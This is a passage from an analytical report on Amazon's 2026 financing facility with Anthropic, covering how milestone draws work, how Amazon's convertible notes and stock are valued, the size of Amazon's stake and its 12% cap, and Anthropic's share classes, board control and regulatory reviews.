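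| Step | Opened so far | Drawn so far | Ready to draw | Left under the limit | Security issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | None |
| First milestone | 30 | 0 | 30 | 100 | None |
| First draw, of 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 80 | Convertible notes |
| Second milestone | 60 | 20 | 40 | 80 | None |
| Stock market listing | 60 | 20 | 40 | 80 | None |
| Second draw, of 25 | 60 | 45 | 15 | 55 | Common stock |
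| Third milestone | 100 | 45 | 55 | 55 | None |
| 30 months after the listing | 100 | 45 | 0 | 0 | None |

The $10 million that the startup did not take in its first draw stayed available. The listing only started the countdown and changed the security that the cloud company could receive; it did not increase the amount available. If the startup issued its stock at a market price of $10 a share, it had to issue 2.5 million new shares for the second draw.

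On the expiry date, $55 million lapses. The startup never needed it, so its shareholders avoided giving up shares or notes in exchange. But if the cloud company had reached the third milestone a month after that date, the startup could not have taken that $40 million even if it had wanted to.

Amazon's reported $15 billion is the amount left under the facility's limit. Neither company has published how much money is ready to draw.

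### Amazon's $5 billion option

The option was the only part of the arrangement that let Amazon invest on its own initiative. Without it, Amazon could have delivered all the capacity and still received no new securities if Anthropic had never drawn on the facility.

Amazon used the whole option in Series H, so it can no longer force any of the remaining money into Anthropic under this agreement.

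GIC (2026), the Singaporean state fund that helped lead the Series H round, also published the round's announcement, which counts Amazon's $5 billion as "previously committed". However, Amazon had an option to buy those shares, not an obligation. Both descriptions can be true if "committed" refers to the facility, because Amazon had already promised up to $20 billion through it and moved $5 billion of that into the round.

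The option turned out to be valuable. Cape Fear Advisors report that Anthropic split each share into ten in September, which makes the Series H price equivalent to $58.90. At that price, $5 billion bought about 84.9 million of today's shares, whereas it would have bought 60.2 million at the listing price of $83. Amazon knew in May that a draw might come much later or never, though it could not have known the listing price.

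Anthropic got the cash early, but it gave up $5 billion of money that it could have left undrawn.

It is unclear which part of the facility the option reduced. In the worked example, suppose the cloud company had invested $10 million through an option before the first milestone, lowering the limit to $90 million. At the first milestone, the startup could draw only $20 million if the reduction came off that milestone, or still $30 million if it came off the last. Similarly, Amazon's purchase may have removed either the first $5 billion that Anthropic could have drawn or the last $5 billion.

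### What price does Anthropic pay for the money?

The cost of a draw depends on terms that Amazon left out of its 10-Q. For notes, these are the interest rate, maturity date, events that count as a default and price at which the notes convert into shares. For common stock, it is the issue price. The details Rijo found blacked out include at least some of the conversion prices.

The Broadcom agreement shows what interest and default terms can look like. Its notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if they are issued during a period of breach. Each quarter, Anthropic adds the interest to its debt instead of paying it in cash. Nothing suggests that Amazon's notes carry the same rates, and a lender that expects to profit from conversion will often accept a lower rate.

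The interest on Amazon's older notes hardly matters, because the notes convert into shares at a small fraction of the listing price. It would matter much more on a new note whose conversion price was close to the market price. For example, if Anthropic issued a $1 billion note convertible at $80 and the shares rose to $100, Amazon could convert it into stock worth $1.25 billion. If the shares fell to $60, the stock would be worth only $750 million, and Amazon would be better off being repaid. The note's value would then depend on the interest rate, the maturity date and Anthropic's ability to pay.

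For draws in stock, the main uncertainty is whether the issue price follows the market. Two hypothetical prices show how much this could matter:

| Hypothetical issue price | Shares for $15 billion | Compared with shares outstanding after the listing |
|---|---|---|
| $83, the listing price | 181 million | 1.4% |
| $25.91, the February 2026 price after the split | 579 million | 4.4% |

A price based on the market is more likely, because the companies already use one in a related contract. Cape Fear Advisors report that the notes left over from the listing convert at the lowest of three prices, one of which is a 10-day average of the share price. A similar average would be a natural way to price a draw, though neither company has said the facility uses one.

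If the price is fixed, Anthropic is protected by its freedom to refuse the money. It would not sell shares to Amazon for $25.91 while the public was paying $83. But if the market price fell to $15, Anthropic would want to sell at $25.91, and Amazon would have to pay it. If the price instead followed the market, Amazon would still have to buy, but only at the market price.

### What did the listing change?

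Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The contract has its own definition of a liquidity event, but Amazon gave "an Anthropic initial public offering" as an example of one, so the listing almost certainly qualifies. If so, the facility should expire around 19 May 2029. The date could differ slightly if the contract defines the event as the completion of the share sale instead of the first day of trading.

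Capacity that arrives after May 2029 will probably come too late to release any money. That date is 37 months after the companies signed the agreement, while Anthropic's spending commitment to AWS lasts about ten years. If the milestones covered all 5 gigawatts and Amazon delivered the capacity at an even pace over ten years, less than a third of the facility would become available in time.

The actual schedule starts faster than that, and the companies may have tied the milestones to the early deliveries. Even so, Anthropic has reason to care about delays, because one that lasts past the deadline could end Amazon's duty to pay. The contract may extend the deadline if Amazon is late, but neither company has disclosed such a clause.

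#### Stock or notes?

The listing should also have changed what Amazon receives for a draw, from notes to common stock. But Amazon wrote in its second-quarter 10-Q, as quoted by AllMind, that draws after a listing take the form of common stock "subject to our ownership cap", a condition missing from its first description.

That 12% cap already prevented Amazon from converting notes at the listing. Those notes still represent about 1.55 billion shares, and Cape Fear Advisors report that Amazon has chosen not to waive the cap.

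So a draw today might not produce any stock. Amazon's sentence most naturally means that Anthropic issues stock where the cap allows it and convertible notes otherwise. In that case, Anthropic can still get its money, but the listing has changed the form of a draw less than the first-quarter 10-Q suggested. The sentence could also mean, more strictly, that Anthropic must wait for room under the cap. That would make the facility much less useful, and a company that wanted dependable financing seems unlikely to have agreed to it.

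Room under the cap grows slowly as Anthropic issues shares to other holders. At the listing price, a $15 billion draw would require about 181 million shares. To fit those within a 12% limit, Anthropic would first have to issue roughly 1.3 billion shares to others, about a tenth of the number now outstanding. This assumes that Amazon's older notes don't use up the room first. Amazon could make room more quickly by selling some of its shares or waiving the cap.

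The difference between convertible notes and common stock matters for Anthropic's accounts. Anthropic records convertible notes as debt at their estimated market value, so it reports a loss when its shares become more valuable. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and that $72.4 billion of this came from revaluing notes and similar instruments. New notes could add to these swings, but common stock would not, because a company does not revalue its own common stock.

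### Has Anthropic drawn any money?

Anthropic had drawn nothing by the end of June, and the later figures suggest that it also drew little or nothing before the listing.

A draw before the listing would have increased what Anthropic owed on its notes. But the $6.2 billion of principal in the final prospectus is close to the roughly $5.9 billion that Amazon's remaining notes had cost at the end of March, before the facility existed. A draw of even $2 billion should have brought the total to around $8 billion.

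This comparison covers all of Anthropic's notes, since Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon held every one outstanding at the end of September. The comparison could miss a draw in October or November if the $6.2 billion figure dates from the end of the third quarter. But Anthropic was selling shares to the public then and would have had to tell buyers about a large new debt to its biggest supplier-investor.

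Amazon's third-quarter accounts also make an unreported purchase of preferred stock unlikely. Amazon carried its preferred stock at $92.5 billion on 30 September. That equals the $32.0 billion it recorded in March, plus the two $5 billion purchases and the $50.5 billion increase in value that it reported for the second quarter. The total rose by only $39 million in the third quarter, which Cape Fear Advisors attribute to a price adjustment.

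None of this reveals whether any money has become available, because opening part of the facility would not change any of these figures.

As of early December, no quarterly or annual report covers the period since the listing. Both companies' year-end reports for 2026, due early next year, should include any draw made in the last weeks of the year. A large draw in stock might become public sooner, because SEC rules generally require a listed company to report an unregistered sale of at least 1% of a class of its shares within four business days.

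### Does Anthropic still need the money?

Anthropic has little immediate need for another $15 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculated that the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing, out of $141 billion raised since its founding. He estimated that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The large loss Anthropic reported for those months is therefore a poor measure of its need for cash.

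The listing then raised $81.3 billion, and the private sale to suppliers raised another $26 billion. Together with the earlier cash, the total is as much as $238 billion, and $15 billion is about 6% of that. Anthropic may have received somewhat less, because it had to pay the banks and because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for existing stockholders to sell some of the shares in the offering. The company gets nothing from those sales.

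Anthropic's future bills are much larger than its cash. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed roughly $800 billion to computing and expects it to need still more. These payments are spread over years, and Anthropic's revenue can cover part of them. Mowshowitz cites third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, or about $1.8 billion in adjusted operating profit. If growth slowed while the bills kept rising, even a very large cash reserve could run down quickly.

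The facility would help only a little in that case. The remaining $15 billion is less than 2% of the estimated commitments. It would cover about 16 months of Anthropic's promised payments to AWS, which average $11 billion a year.

Anthropic can now also sell new shares on the stock market, which it could not do in April. If the facility uses the market price, selling to Amazon instead would save Anthropic little. The banks in the listing charged about 56 cents on each $83 share, according to Cape Fear Advisors. At that rate, the fee on a $15 billion sale would be about $100 million, or 0.7%.

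The facility is most useful to Anthropic as insurance. After a market crash or a bad year for Anthropic, public investors may refuse to buy new shares or may buy only at a steep discount. Amazon would still have to fund any valid draw on the part of the facility that is open. Anthropic has disclosed no fee for leaving the money undrawn, so it should probably wait unless the undisclosed price terms make Amazon's money unusually cheap. Any undrawn balance will lapse in 2029.

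## How large is Amazon's stake in Anthropic?

Amazon owned about 14.5% of Anthropic's shares after the November 2026 listing. It also held notes that would raise its stake to about 23% if it could convert them all. Amazon has paid $18 billion for the shares and notes, which together were worth about $289 billion at the listing price and about $417 billion at the price in early December.

Published figures for the stake differ widely. Some come from Amazon's accounts and others from the share price, and many leave out the notes.

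### The stake in Amazon's accounts

The carrying value Amazon records for its Anthropic securities is partly an estimate. The December and March figures below come from Amazon's first-quarter 10-Q, and the September figures come from Cape Fear Advisors.

| Date | Convertible notes | Preferred stock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $45.8 billion | $14.8 billion | $60.6 billion |
| 31 March 2026 | $42.2 billion | $32.0 billion | $74.2 billion |
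| 30 September 2026 | $146.2 billion | $92.5 billion | $238.7 billion |

The total more than tripled in the six months to September, and only $10 billion of the increase was new money.

Amazon values the notes and the stock by different rules. It classifies the notes as "available-for-sale" debt, so it must estimate their market value every quarter. The estimate accounts for recent and expected share sales, the likely timing of a liquidity event, and a discount because the notes are hard to trade. Preferred stock in a private company stays at its recorded value until someone pays a different price for similar stock or the investment is clearly worth less than its recorded value.

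Suppose an investor holds a note and some preferred stock in a startup, each recorded at $100. If the startup does well for six months but sells no shares, the investor might raise the note's recorded value to $150 but would leave the stock's at $100. If the startup then sells new stock at twice the old price, the investor raises the recorded value of its stock to $200.

Cape Fear Advisors calculated that on 30 September 2026, Amazon carried its Anthropic preferred stock at about $56.40 a share and its convertible notes at about $79.44 for each share they could convert into. (All share prices and share counts in this section are adjusted for September's ten-for-one split.) The value of the preferred stock was close to the May funding round's price of $58.90. Amazon valued the notes much higher because it could take the coming stock market listing into account.

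### How the gains reached Amazon's profits

Amazon also records gains differently under the two rules. An increase in the recorded value of its preferred stock counts as profit, while an increase in the recorded value of its notes goes into a separate part of shareholders' equity and does not affect profit until Amazon converts or sells the notes.

In its first-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic. That was about 42% of its pre-tax income for the quarter. The 10-Q shows two parts:

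- **$12.3 billion** came from raising the value of preferred stock, mainly because Anthropic had sold shares at a higher price in February.
- **$4.5 billion** came from converting some notes. Amazon had already recorded this gain in equity, and the conversion moved it into profit.

The second-quarter gain was much larger. Most of Amazon's $53.4 billion of other income that quarter came from its Anthropic stake, including a $50.5 billion increase in the value of its preferred stock after the May round. There was no new funding round in the third quarter, and the adjustment was only $39 million.

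These three increases in the preferred stock add up to about $62.9 billion. Lichtenberg reports the same amount as Amazon's gain on all its private investments over the nine months, so nearly all of that gain came from Anthropic. Including the $4.5 billion from the conversion, Anthropic added about $67 billion to Amazon's pre-tax profit over that period, although Amazon received no cash.

The notes rose by $104 billion between March and September without affecting profit, so Amazon's earnings left out the larger part of the gain.

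Some of that gain should appear in Amazon's fourth-quarter profit. At the listing, Amazon converted about 16% of its notes, which at $83 a share would move roughly $23 billion into profit. Other companies also paid $83 for the same class of nonvoting stock that Amazon received for its preferred shares. Revaluing those shares from their September value to $83 would add about $44 billion. The final amounts will depend on how Amazon accounts for the new stock and, probably, on the share price at the end of December.

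### Two values for the same notes

Anthropic also has to value the notes because it owes them, and it carried them at $130.5 billion on 30 September, $15.7 billion less than Amazon did. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic's figure is about $70.91 a share, compared with $79.44 for Amazon's.

Cape Fear Advisors expected some gap because the market value of a debt depends partly on whether the borrower can repay it, and because the two companies measure from different positions. But it found no explanation for the size of the gap.

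Credit risk probably explains only a small part of the gap. Nearly all of the notes' value comes from the shares they can be converted into, and the sum originally lent was only $6.2 billion. Even if Anthropic had assumed it would repay none of it, that would explain less than half of the gap.

Different assumptions about the shares are a more likely cause. Both companies could have valued a freely tradable share at $80 and still reached figures close to these if Amazon applied a 1% discount because the notes were hard to sell and Anthropic applied an 11% discount. They might also have assumed different listing prices or dates. Neither company has published enough detail to show which assumption mattered most.

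Anthropic recorded a charge of $94.3 billion in the nine months to September for the rising value of its notes. If the whole charge relates to Amazon's notes, Anthropic must have carried them at about $41 billion at the end of 2025, when Amazon carried them at $45.8 billion. Anthropic's figure would then have been about 10% lower than Amazon's in December and 11% lower in September. Such a steady difference suggests that the companies use different valuation methods, rather than that they disagreed about one event. However, part of the charge may relate to notes that other investors held earlier in the year.

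The 1.84 billion shares underlying the notes were soon worth $152.8 billion at the market price of $83 a share. That was $6.6 billion more than Amazon's estimate and $22.3 billion more than Anthropic's. Both companies can use a quoted share price in their year-end accounts, so the gap should narrow, but it may not close completely because Amazon still can't convert most of the notes at will.

### From dollars to a percentage

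Dividing each carrying value by its value per share gives the number of shares behind it:

- Notes: $146.2 billion ÷ $79.44 = about 1.84 billion shares
- Preferred stock: $92.5 billion ÷ $56.40 = about 1.64 billion shares

The total is 3.48 billion shares. Cape Fear Advisors needed share counts to work out the values per share, so this total is not independent evidence, but the final prospectus confirms it. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the prospectus lists 1,840,444,962 shares for the notes and puts Amazon's holding after the listing at 1,936,452,353 shares. Of the shares held, 292,768,653 came from notes converted that day, which leaves about 1.64 billion from the preferred stock. Adding these to the shares for the notes gives 3.48 billion.

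Amazon's percentage depends on which other shares are counted. Amazon held 14.6% of the 13.22 billion outstanding Anthropic shares listed in the prospectus. Two days after pricing the shares, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks running the sale had used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the total to 13.37 billion and slightly reduced Amazon's percentage.

A *fully diluted* count also includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, such as those for employees' stock options and Amazon's remaining notes. Cape Fear Advisors added up the prospectus's figures and got 18.14 billion shares, or 18.28 billion including the banks' extra shares.

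| What the percentage measures | Amazon's shares | All shares | Amazon's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Amazon holds now | 1.94 billion | 13.37 billion | 14.5% |
| Amazon converts all its notes, and nobody else receives new shares | 3.48 billion | 14.91 billion | 23.4% |
| Everyone receives all the shares they may be due | 3.48 billion | 18.28 billion | 19.1% |

The prospectus gives 23.6% for the second case because it leaves out the banks' extra shares. Adding the notes' shares to Amazon's holding but not to Anthropic's total would incorrectly give 26%.

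For most purposes, 19% is the best single measure of Amazon's financial interest. The 14.5% figure excludes notes worth well over $100 billion. The 23.4% figure includes Amazon's future shares but not those of Anthropic's employees, many of whom will probably receive theirs.

(Anthropic's outstanding shares include 847 million that it contributed to its Public Benefit Fund, which a wholly owned subsidiary holds. Accountants do not treat these as outstanding. Without them, Amazon's current holding is about 15.5%.)

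#### Which money bought the shares?

Most of Amazon's 3.48 billion shares came from the $8 billion it lent Anthropic between 2023 and 2025. The two purchases of 2026 cost $10 billion and bought about 278 million shares, or 8% of the total, assuming that Amazon paid the February price in April.

By November, Anthropic had disclosed the two conversion prices for the remaining notes, which are about $2.09 and $5.05 a share according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The lower price supports the earlier estimate that Amazon converted notes at $20.93 a share in September 2025, before the split.

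The $6.2 billion of notes that Amazon still held before the listing can become 1.84 billion shares only if about $2.2 billion converts at $2.09 a share and $4.0 billion at $5.05. The $4.0 billion matches Amazon's second commitment, so the notes it had already converted probably all came from its first.

If so, Amazon got a large discount on the last instalment of its second commitment. When it paid that instalment in the fourth quarter of 2025, its notes still converted at $5.05 a share, while Anthropic's most recent investors had paid about $14.10.

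### What does the 12% cap limit?

Amazon holds 14.5% of the outstanding shares despite its 12% ownership cap, so the cap must measure something else.

*Amazon and Google Are Sitting on a $411 Billion Anthropic Windfall* (Ehsan, 2026) describes the limit as 12% of Anthropic's "capitalization", a word that often covers options and other rights to future shares as well as issued shares. Amazon's holding is consistent with this broader count. The 1.936 billion shares it held after the listing are 12% of about 16.1 billion, which is between the outstanding and fully diluted share counts.

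A late change to the listing supports this reading. Shortly before the final prospectus, Anthropic expected to have 13.09 billion shares outstanding, of which Amazon would hold 1.921 billion. Anthropic then enlarged the offering, which raised its total by about 130 million shares and Amazon's holding by 16 million. Amazon's holding therefore grew by about 12% of the total increase, as expected if Amazon was converting up to the limit.

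The broad count is still a hypothesis, because the numbers would be the same if the cap were based only on outstanding shares but excluded about 350 million of Amazon's. We would need the contract's definition to know which is right.

The prospectus confirms that the cap limited Amazon's conversions at the listing. The cap explains the earlier partial conversions less well. After the May round, Amazon's preferred stock represented roughly 10% of the shares implied by Anthropic's valuation, so Amazon may have had room to convert more, depending on what the cap counts. The terms of each note, or Amazon's own preference, may have mattered more at that stage.

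#### Can Amazon ever convert the rest?

Amazon should next be able to convert some of its notes at the end of the quarter, on 31 December 2026. The banks' purchase of 147 million extra shares should have made room for Amazon to convert notes into roughly 20 million shares, or just over 1% of the notes it has left.

On the broad count, Anthropic, which now has 13.37 billion shares outstanding, would have to issue more than 11 billion new shares to others before Amazon could hold all 3.48 billion. But Amazon can waive the cap, or sell shares and convert notes to replace them, so the cap limits how much Amazon can hold at one time more than how much it can eventually receive.

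Amazon has not explained why it kept the cap. It loses little by waiting for now, because the number of shares it is due stays the same as long as the stock trades above about $3.37. The right to repayment gives Amazon some protection if Anthropic fails. A holding below 15% may also attract less attention from regulators.

Amazon can't put off converting the notes indefinitely. If they fall due unconverted and Anthropic has to repay only the money lent plus interest, Amazon would receive a few billion dollars instead of shares worth $128 billion at the listing price. It would therefore have a strong reason to waive the cap or sell some shares before then.

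### What is the stake worth on the market?

Anthropic set the listing price at $83 a share on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). The public trades Class A stock and Amazon holds Class N, but the market price is a fair guide to the value of both. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the two classes have the same financial rights, and a Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer.

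The share price has moved a lot since then. The shares closed their first day at $97.17 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat*, 2026), then fell as low as $73.85 in late November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). As of 3 December, the latest close was $119.68 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026).

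| Share price | Shares Amazon holds | Remaining notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (late November low) | $143 billion | $114 billion | $257 billion |
| $83 (listing price) | $161 billion | $128 billion | $289 billion |
| $97.17 (first day's close) | $188 billion | $150 billion | $339 billion |
| $119.68 (early December) | $232 billion | $185 billion | $417 billion |

Each $1 change in Anthropic's share price changes the value of Amazon's stake by about $3.5 billion. The highest total in the table exceeds the lowest by $160 billion, almost nine times what Amazon has invested. This gap arose within about two weeks.

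As a slight simplification, the table gives each share the notes can convert into the same value as a share Amazon already holds. A buyer might pay less for the notes because Amazon can't convert them freely, or a little more because they carry a right to repayment.

Liverance (2026) calculated in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion* that the Anthropic shares Amazon would hold after the listing were worth about $15 per Amazon share, or 5.5% of Amazon's market value. The calculation used the $83 price and excluded the remaining notes.

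#### Can Amazon sell?

Amazon probably can't sell many of its shares yet. Ehsan reports that most of Anthropic's existing shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the listing, and that certain holders of more than 0.5% agreed to wait up to 365 days. Amazon holds far more than that, so the longer period may well apply to it. The two periods end in mid-May and mid-November 2027, counting from the day Anthropic set the price.

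Even after that, Amazon would struggle to sell all its shares at the quoted price. It holds 1.94 billion, while the whole public offering, one of the largest ever, was 1.13 billion. Selling quickly would push the price down, and Amazon would owe tax on its gain. It therefore could not expect to raise the full $417 billion that its stake is worth on paper.

### How accurate were the earlier estimates?

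Before Anthropic published its prospectus, outsiders had to estimate Amazon's percentage stake. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon did not disclose the figure and that estimates based on Amazon's filings were in the "mid-to-high teens".

Those estimates were reasonable but slightly low. The price and valuation in the May round imply that Anthropic had about 16.4 billion shares. Amazon's 3.48 billion shares would be 21% of that, or 19% if the valuation excluded the shares due on Amazon's notes.

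The obvious way to make such an estimate is to divide Amazon's carrying value by Anthropic's valuation, but the answer depends heavily on the dates:

- The March carrying value of $74.2 billion is 19.5% of the $380 billion valuation from February.
- The same $74.2 billion is only 7.7% of the $965 billion valuation from May.
- The September carrying value of $238.7 billion is 24.7% of the May valuation.

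The first result is roughly accurate because the two figures are only weeks apart. The second compares an old carrying value with a new valuation. The third is too high because Amazon had already raised the value of its notes in expectation of the listing, while Anthropic's last official valuation was four months old.

The figures that the press published in November are more reliable because they come from Anthropic's own share counts. Technopolis News gives Amazon's stake as 14.7%, or 23.8% with all the notes, while Lichtenberg gives 14.6% and 23.6%. The two differ because the first pair comes from a filing of 17 November and the second from the final prospectus, issued after Anthropic had enlarged the offering.

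Liverance valued the stake at $159 billion. A week earlier, Reuters, as cited by Ehsan, had put it at $271.8 billion, despite using a lower share price. Reuters' figure was higher because it included the remaining notes, which Liverance left out.

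## What say does Amazon have in how Anthropic is run?

Amazon has very little formal say in Anthropic's affairs, although it owns a larger share than any other supplier. Its shares carry no ordinary vote, and it has no seat on the board. Anthropic's founders and an independent trust choose the directors. Amazon has some informal influence because it supplies computing capacity that Anthropic couldn't quickly replace. That influence probably affects prices and delivery dates more than who leads Anthropic or what they decide.

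### What Amazon's shares allow

Amazon told the Miami Herald and others in April 2026 that it had no representative on Anthropic's board or trust, and neither company appears to have announced any change since. The preferred stock that Amazon bought had no ordinary vote, and neither does the Class N stock that replaced it at the listing. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the seven companies that bought shares in the private sale alongside the listing also received Class N stock, so Amazon's shares are no weaker than those of Google, Nvidia or Microsoft.

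Class N stock does vote where the law requires it. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law gives each class of stock a separate vote on any charter change that would harm that class in particular. For example, Anthropic would need Class N holders' approval to reduce their dividends below those on Class A. Amazon owns close to half of the Class N shares whose owners are publicly known, excluding shares in Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund, which probably couldn't vote. Amazon could therefore come close to blocking such a change by itself. The class vote protects Amazon's money but doesn't help it choose directors or set strategy.

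Amazon also has some rights that don't depend on voting. Delaware lets any stockholder inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as looking into suspected misconduct. Stockholders who together own at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can also sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the company's public purpose. Many ordinary investment funds will have the same rights.

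Amazon can't gain votes by selling, either. When a sale turns its Class N shares into Class A, the buyer gets the votes.

### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic has five classes of common stock. The table combines the descriptions in Anthropic's registration statement with Zinner's count of the board seats.

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, at one vote per share | Yes |
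| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Amazon and other business partners | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |

The general vote covers most matters put to stockholders, including the election of the other three directors. The founders' single Class F share always carries more votes than all the Class A shares combined, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. The registration statement warns that public investors generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote.

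The founders can use this power only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A stock, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share disappears if fewer than three founders remain, for 90 days, in the company that holds it. The Class A holders would then control the general vote, and Amazon would still have no part in it.

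Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help keep the company to its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic published its final prospectus. Its chair is Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Zinner reports that trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote. They must notify a committee of Anthropic's board before appointing someone, but no investor has to approve the choice.

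The board has a limited check on the trust, which applies to one of the trust's four directors. If the trust wants to appoint that director, or remove them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and send the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement to mean that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they hold the Class F share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Amazon has no role in any of these procedures.

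#### Would votes have helped Amazon?

Voting shares would have given Amazon little power under this structure. Anthropic has roughly 8.6 billion Class A shares, judging by its total share count and the known holdings of Class N. If Amazon's 1.94 billion shares were also Class A, they would make up about 18% of the class. But the class has only 49.9% of the general vote, so Amazon would have about 9%. The founders could outvote it whenever they agreed with each other, and the trust would still elect most of the board.

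Votes would have mattered more before the listing, when investors did elect a director. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as it stood in early October. The holders of voting preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, with one seat vacant. Amazon's preferred stock carried no votes, so Amazon had no part in electing Razavi.

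Under earlier versions of Anthropic's charter, loops writes, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the director in her seat, whom the preferred stockholders elected. A private agreement listed those decisions. This gave investors something like a veto, but Amazon had no vote in choosing the director who held it.

### What do the contracts add?

A large investor can negotiate rights that its shares do not give it. Rijo reported that Anthropic's October filing included an investors' rights agreement and the financing agreements with AWS, the two most likely places to find such rights.

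An investors' rights agreement typically entitles large investors to regular accounts and budgets while a company is private. It also usually helps them sell their shares to the public after a listing. The rights to information normally end when the company lists, since it must then publish its accounts.

The table lists the rights that a company in Amazon's position might want.

| Right | What it would give Amazon | What is publicly known |
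|---|---|---|
| Board seat | A vote on the board's decisions | Amazon said in April that it had none |
| Board observer | A place at meetings without a vote | No such right reported |
| Information rights | Accounts, budgets or forecasts that other investors don't see | No current right reported |
| Consent rights | A veto over certain decisions, such as a large loan | No such right reported |
| Rights on a sale of Anthropic | A chance to bid first, or early repayment of its notes | No terms reported |

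Amazon could still have some of these rights even though none have been reported, because some text is redacted and the cloud contract is missing. But Anthropic could not properly have hidden a right to veto a merger or the choice of chief executive, since that would clearly be material to investors. The missing text could more easily include narrower rights, such as advance notice of a new financing.

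Amazon almost certainly received private financial information about Anthropic before the listing. It had to estimate the market value of its notes every quarter, which would have been very hard without Anthropic's accounts. It may still receive some information as a supplier, because it needs to know how much capacity Anthropic expects to use.

#### What if someone tried to buy Anthropic?

Amazon could not use its shares to block a sale of Anthropic, because nonvoting stock generally has no vote on a merger under Delaware law. The board would have to approve the deal first, and the trust elects most of the board. Stockholders would then vote, and the founders would have enough votes to pass or defeat the deal.

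Amazon's notes could matter more if Anthropic were sold, because convertible notes commonly specify what happens when the borrower changes hands. The lender may be able to convert early or demand repayment, sometimes with a premium. The notes that Amazon still holds can convert into about 1.55 billion shares, so a buyer would need to know what Amazon was due. Neither company has described these terms in its public summaries of the notes.

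The known limits on ownership and sales restrict Amazon rather than Anthropic. Amazon can own no more than 12% of Anthropic, and it probably can't sell shares for a time after the listing.

#### Less disclosure for nonvoting holders

Amazon's lack of votes also affects what the public learns about it. A prospectus has one section on the company's main stockholders and another on the company's dealings with people and businesses close to it. The rules for both depend largely on who holds voting securities. Cape Fear Advisors pointed out that because Amazon and Google own only nonvoting stock, Anthropic's largest business relationships fall outside the sections meant to disclose such ties.

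For the same reason, Amazon probably doesn't have to file the reports that the SEC requires from anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting stock. Investors can still learn a lot from Amazon's accounts. Cape Fear Advisors compared 18 relationships between Anthropic and its partners. In only four did both sides name each other in their 2026 filings, and of those four partners, only Amazon named Anthropic in its latest regular report.

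### What have regulators found?

Regulators' studies of Amazon's partnership with Anthropic predate the 2026 agreement. The most detailed is a January 2025 staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. It covers Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet, as well as OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft.

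The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares in the AI companies and rights to part of their revenue. To varying degrees, they also had rights to be consulted, to control certain matters and to be an exclusive partner. Some also received technical and financial information that competitors could not get. The published findings often describe the partnerships together, so they don't establish which of these rights Amazon held.

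The staff identified three risks to competition. The partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get computing capacity and skilled engineers, make it costly for an AI company to change cloud provider, and give the cloud company sensitive information about a competitor. The report did not accuse Amazon or anyone else of breaking the law.

In September 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that it did not have the power to investigate Amazon's partnership with Anthropic as a merger. Anthropic's annual UK revenue was below the £70 million threshold at the time, and the two companies did not together have a 25% share of any relevant UK market. The CMA therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon could influence Anthropic.

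The CMA did consider that question two months later for Google, which had also invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing. UK merger law covers "material influence", which falls well short of control and can come from commercial ties as well as votes. The CMA concluded that Google had not acquired such influence over Anthropic. That decision is the closest there is to an official answer about Amazon, but the two companies' contracts differed, and both have since invested far more.

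Anthropic would probably meet the UK's revenue threshold for merger review today. Parliament raised the threshold to £100 million of UK revenue in 2025, but Anthropic had total revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and less than 1% of that would be enough if it came from the UK. The Competition and Markets Authority would still have to show that the new terms gave Amazon material influence over Anthropic.

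#### Has anyone reviewed the 2026 terms?

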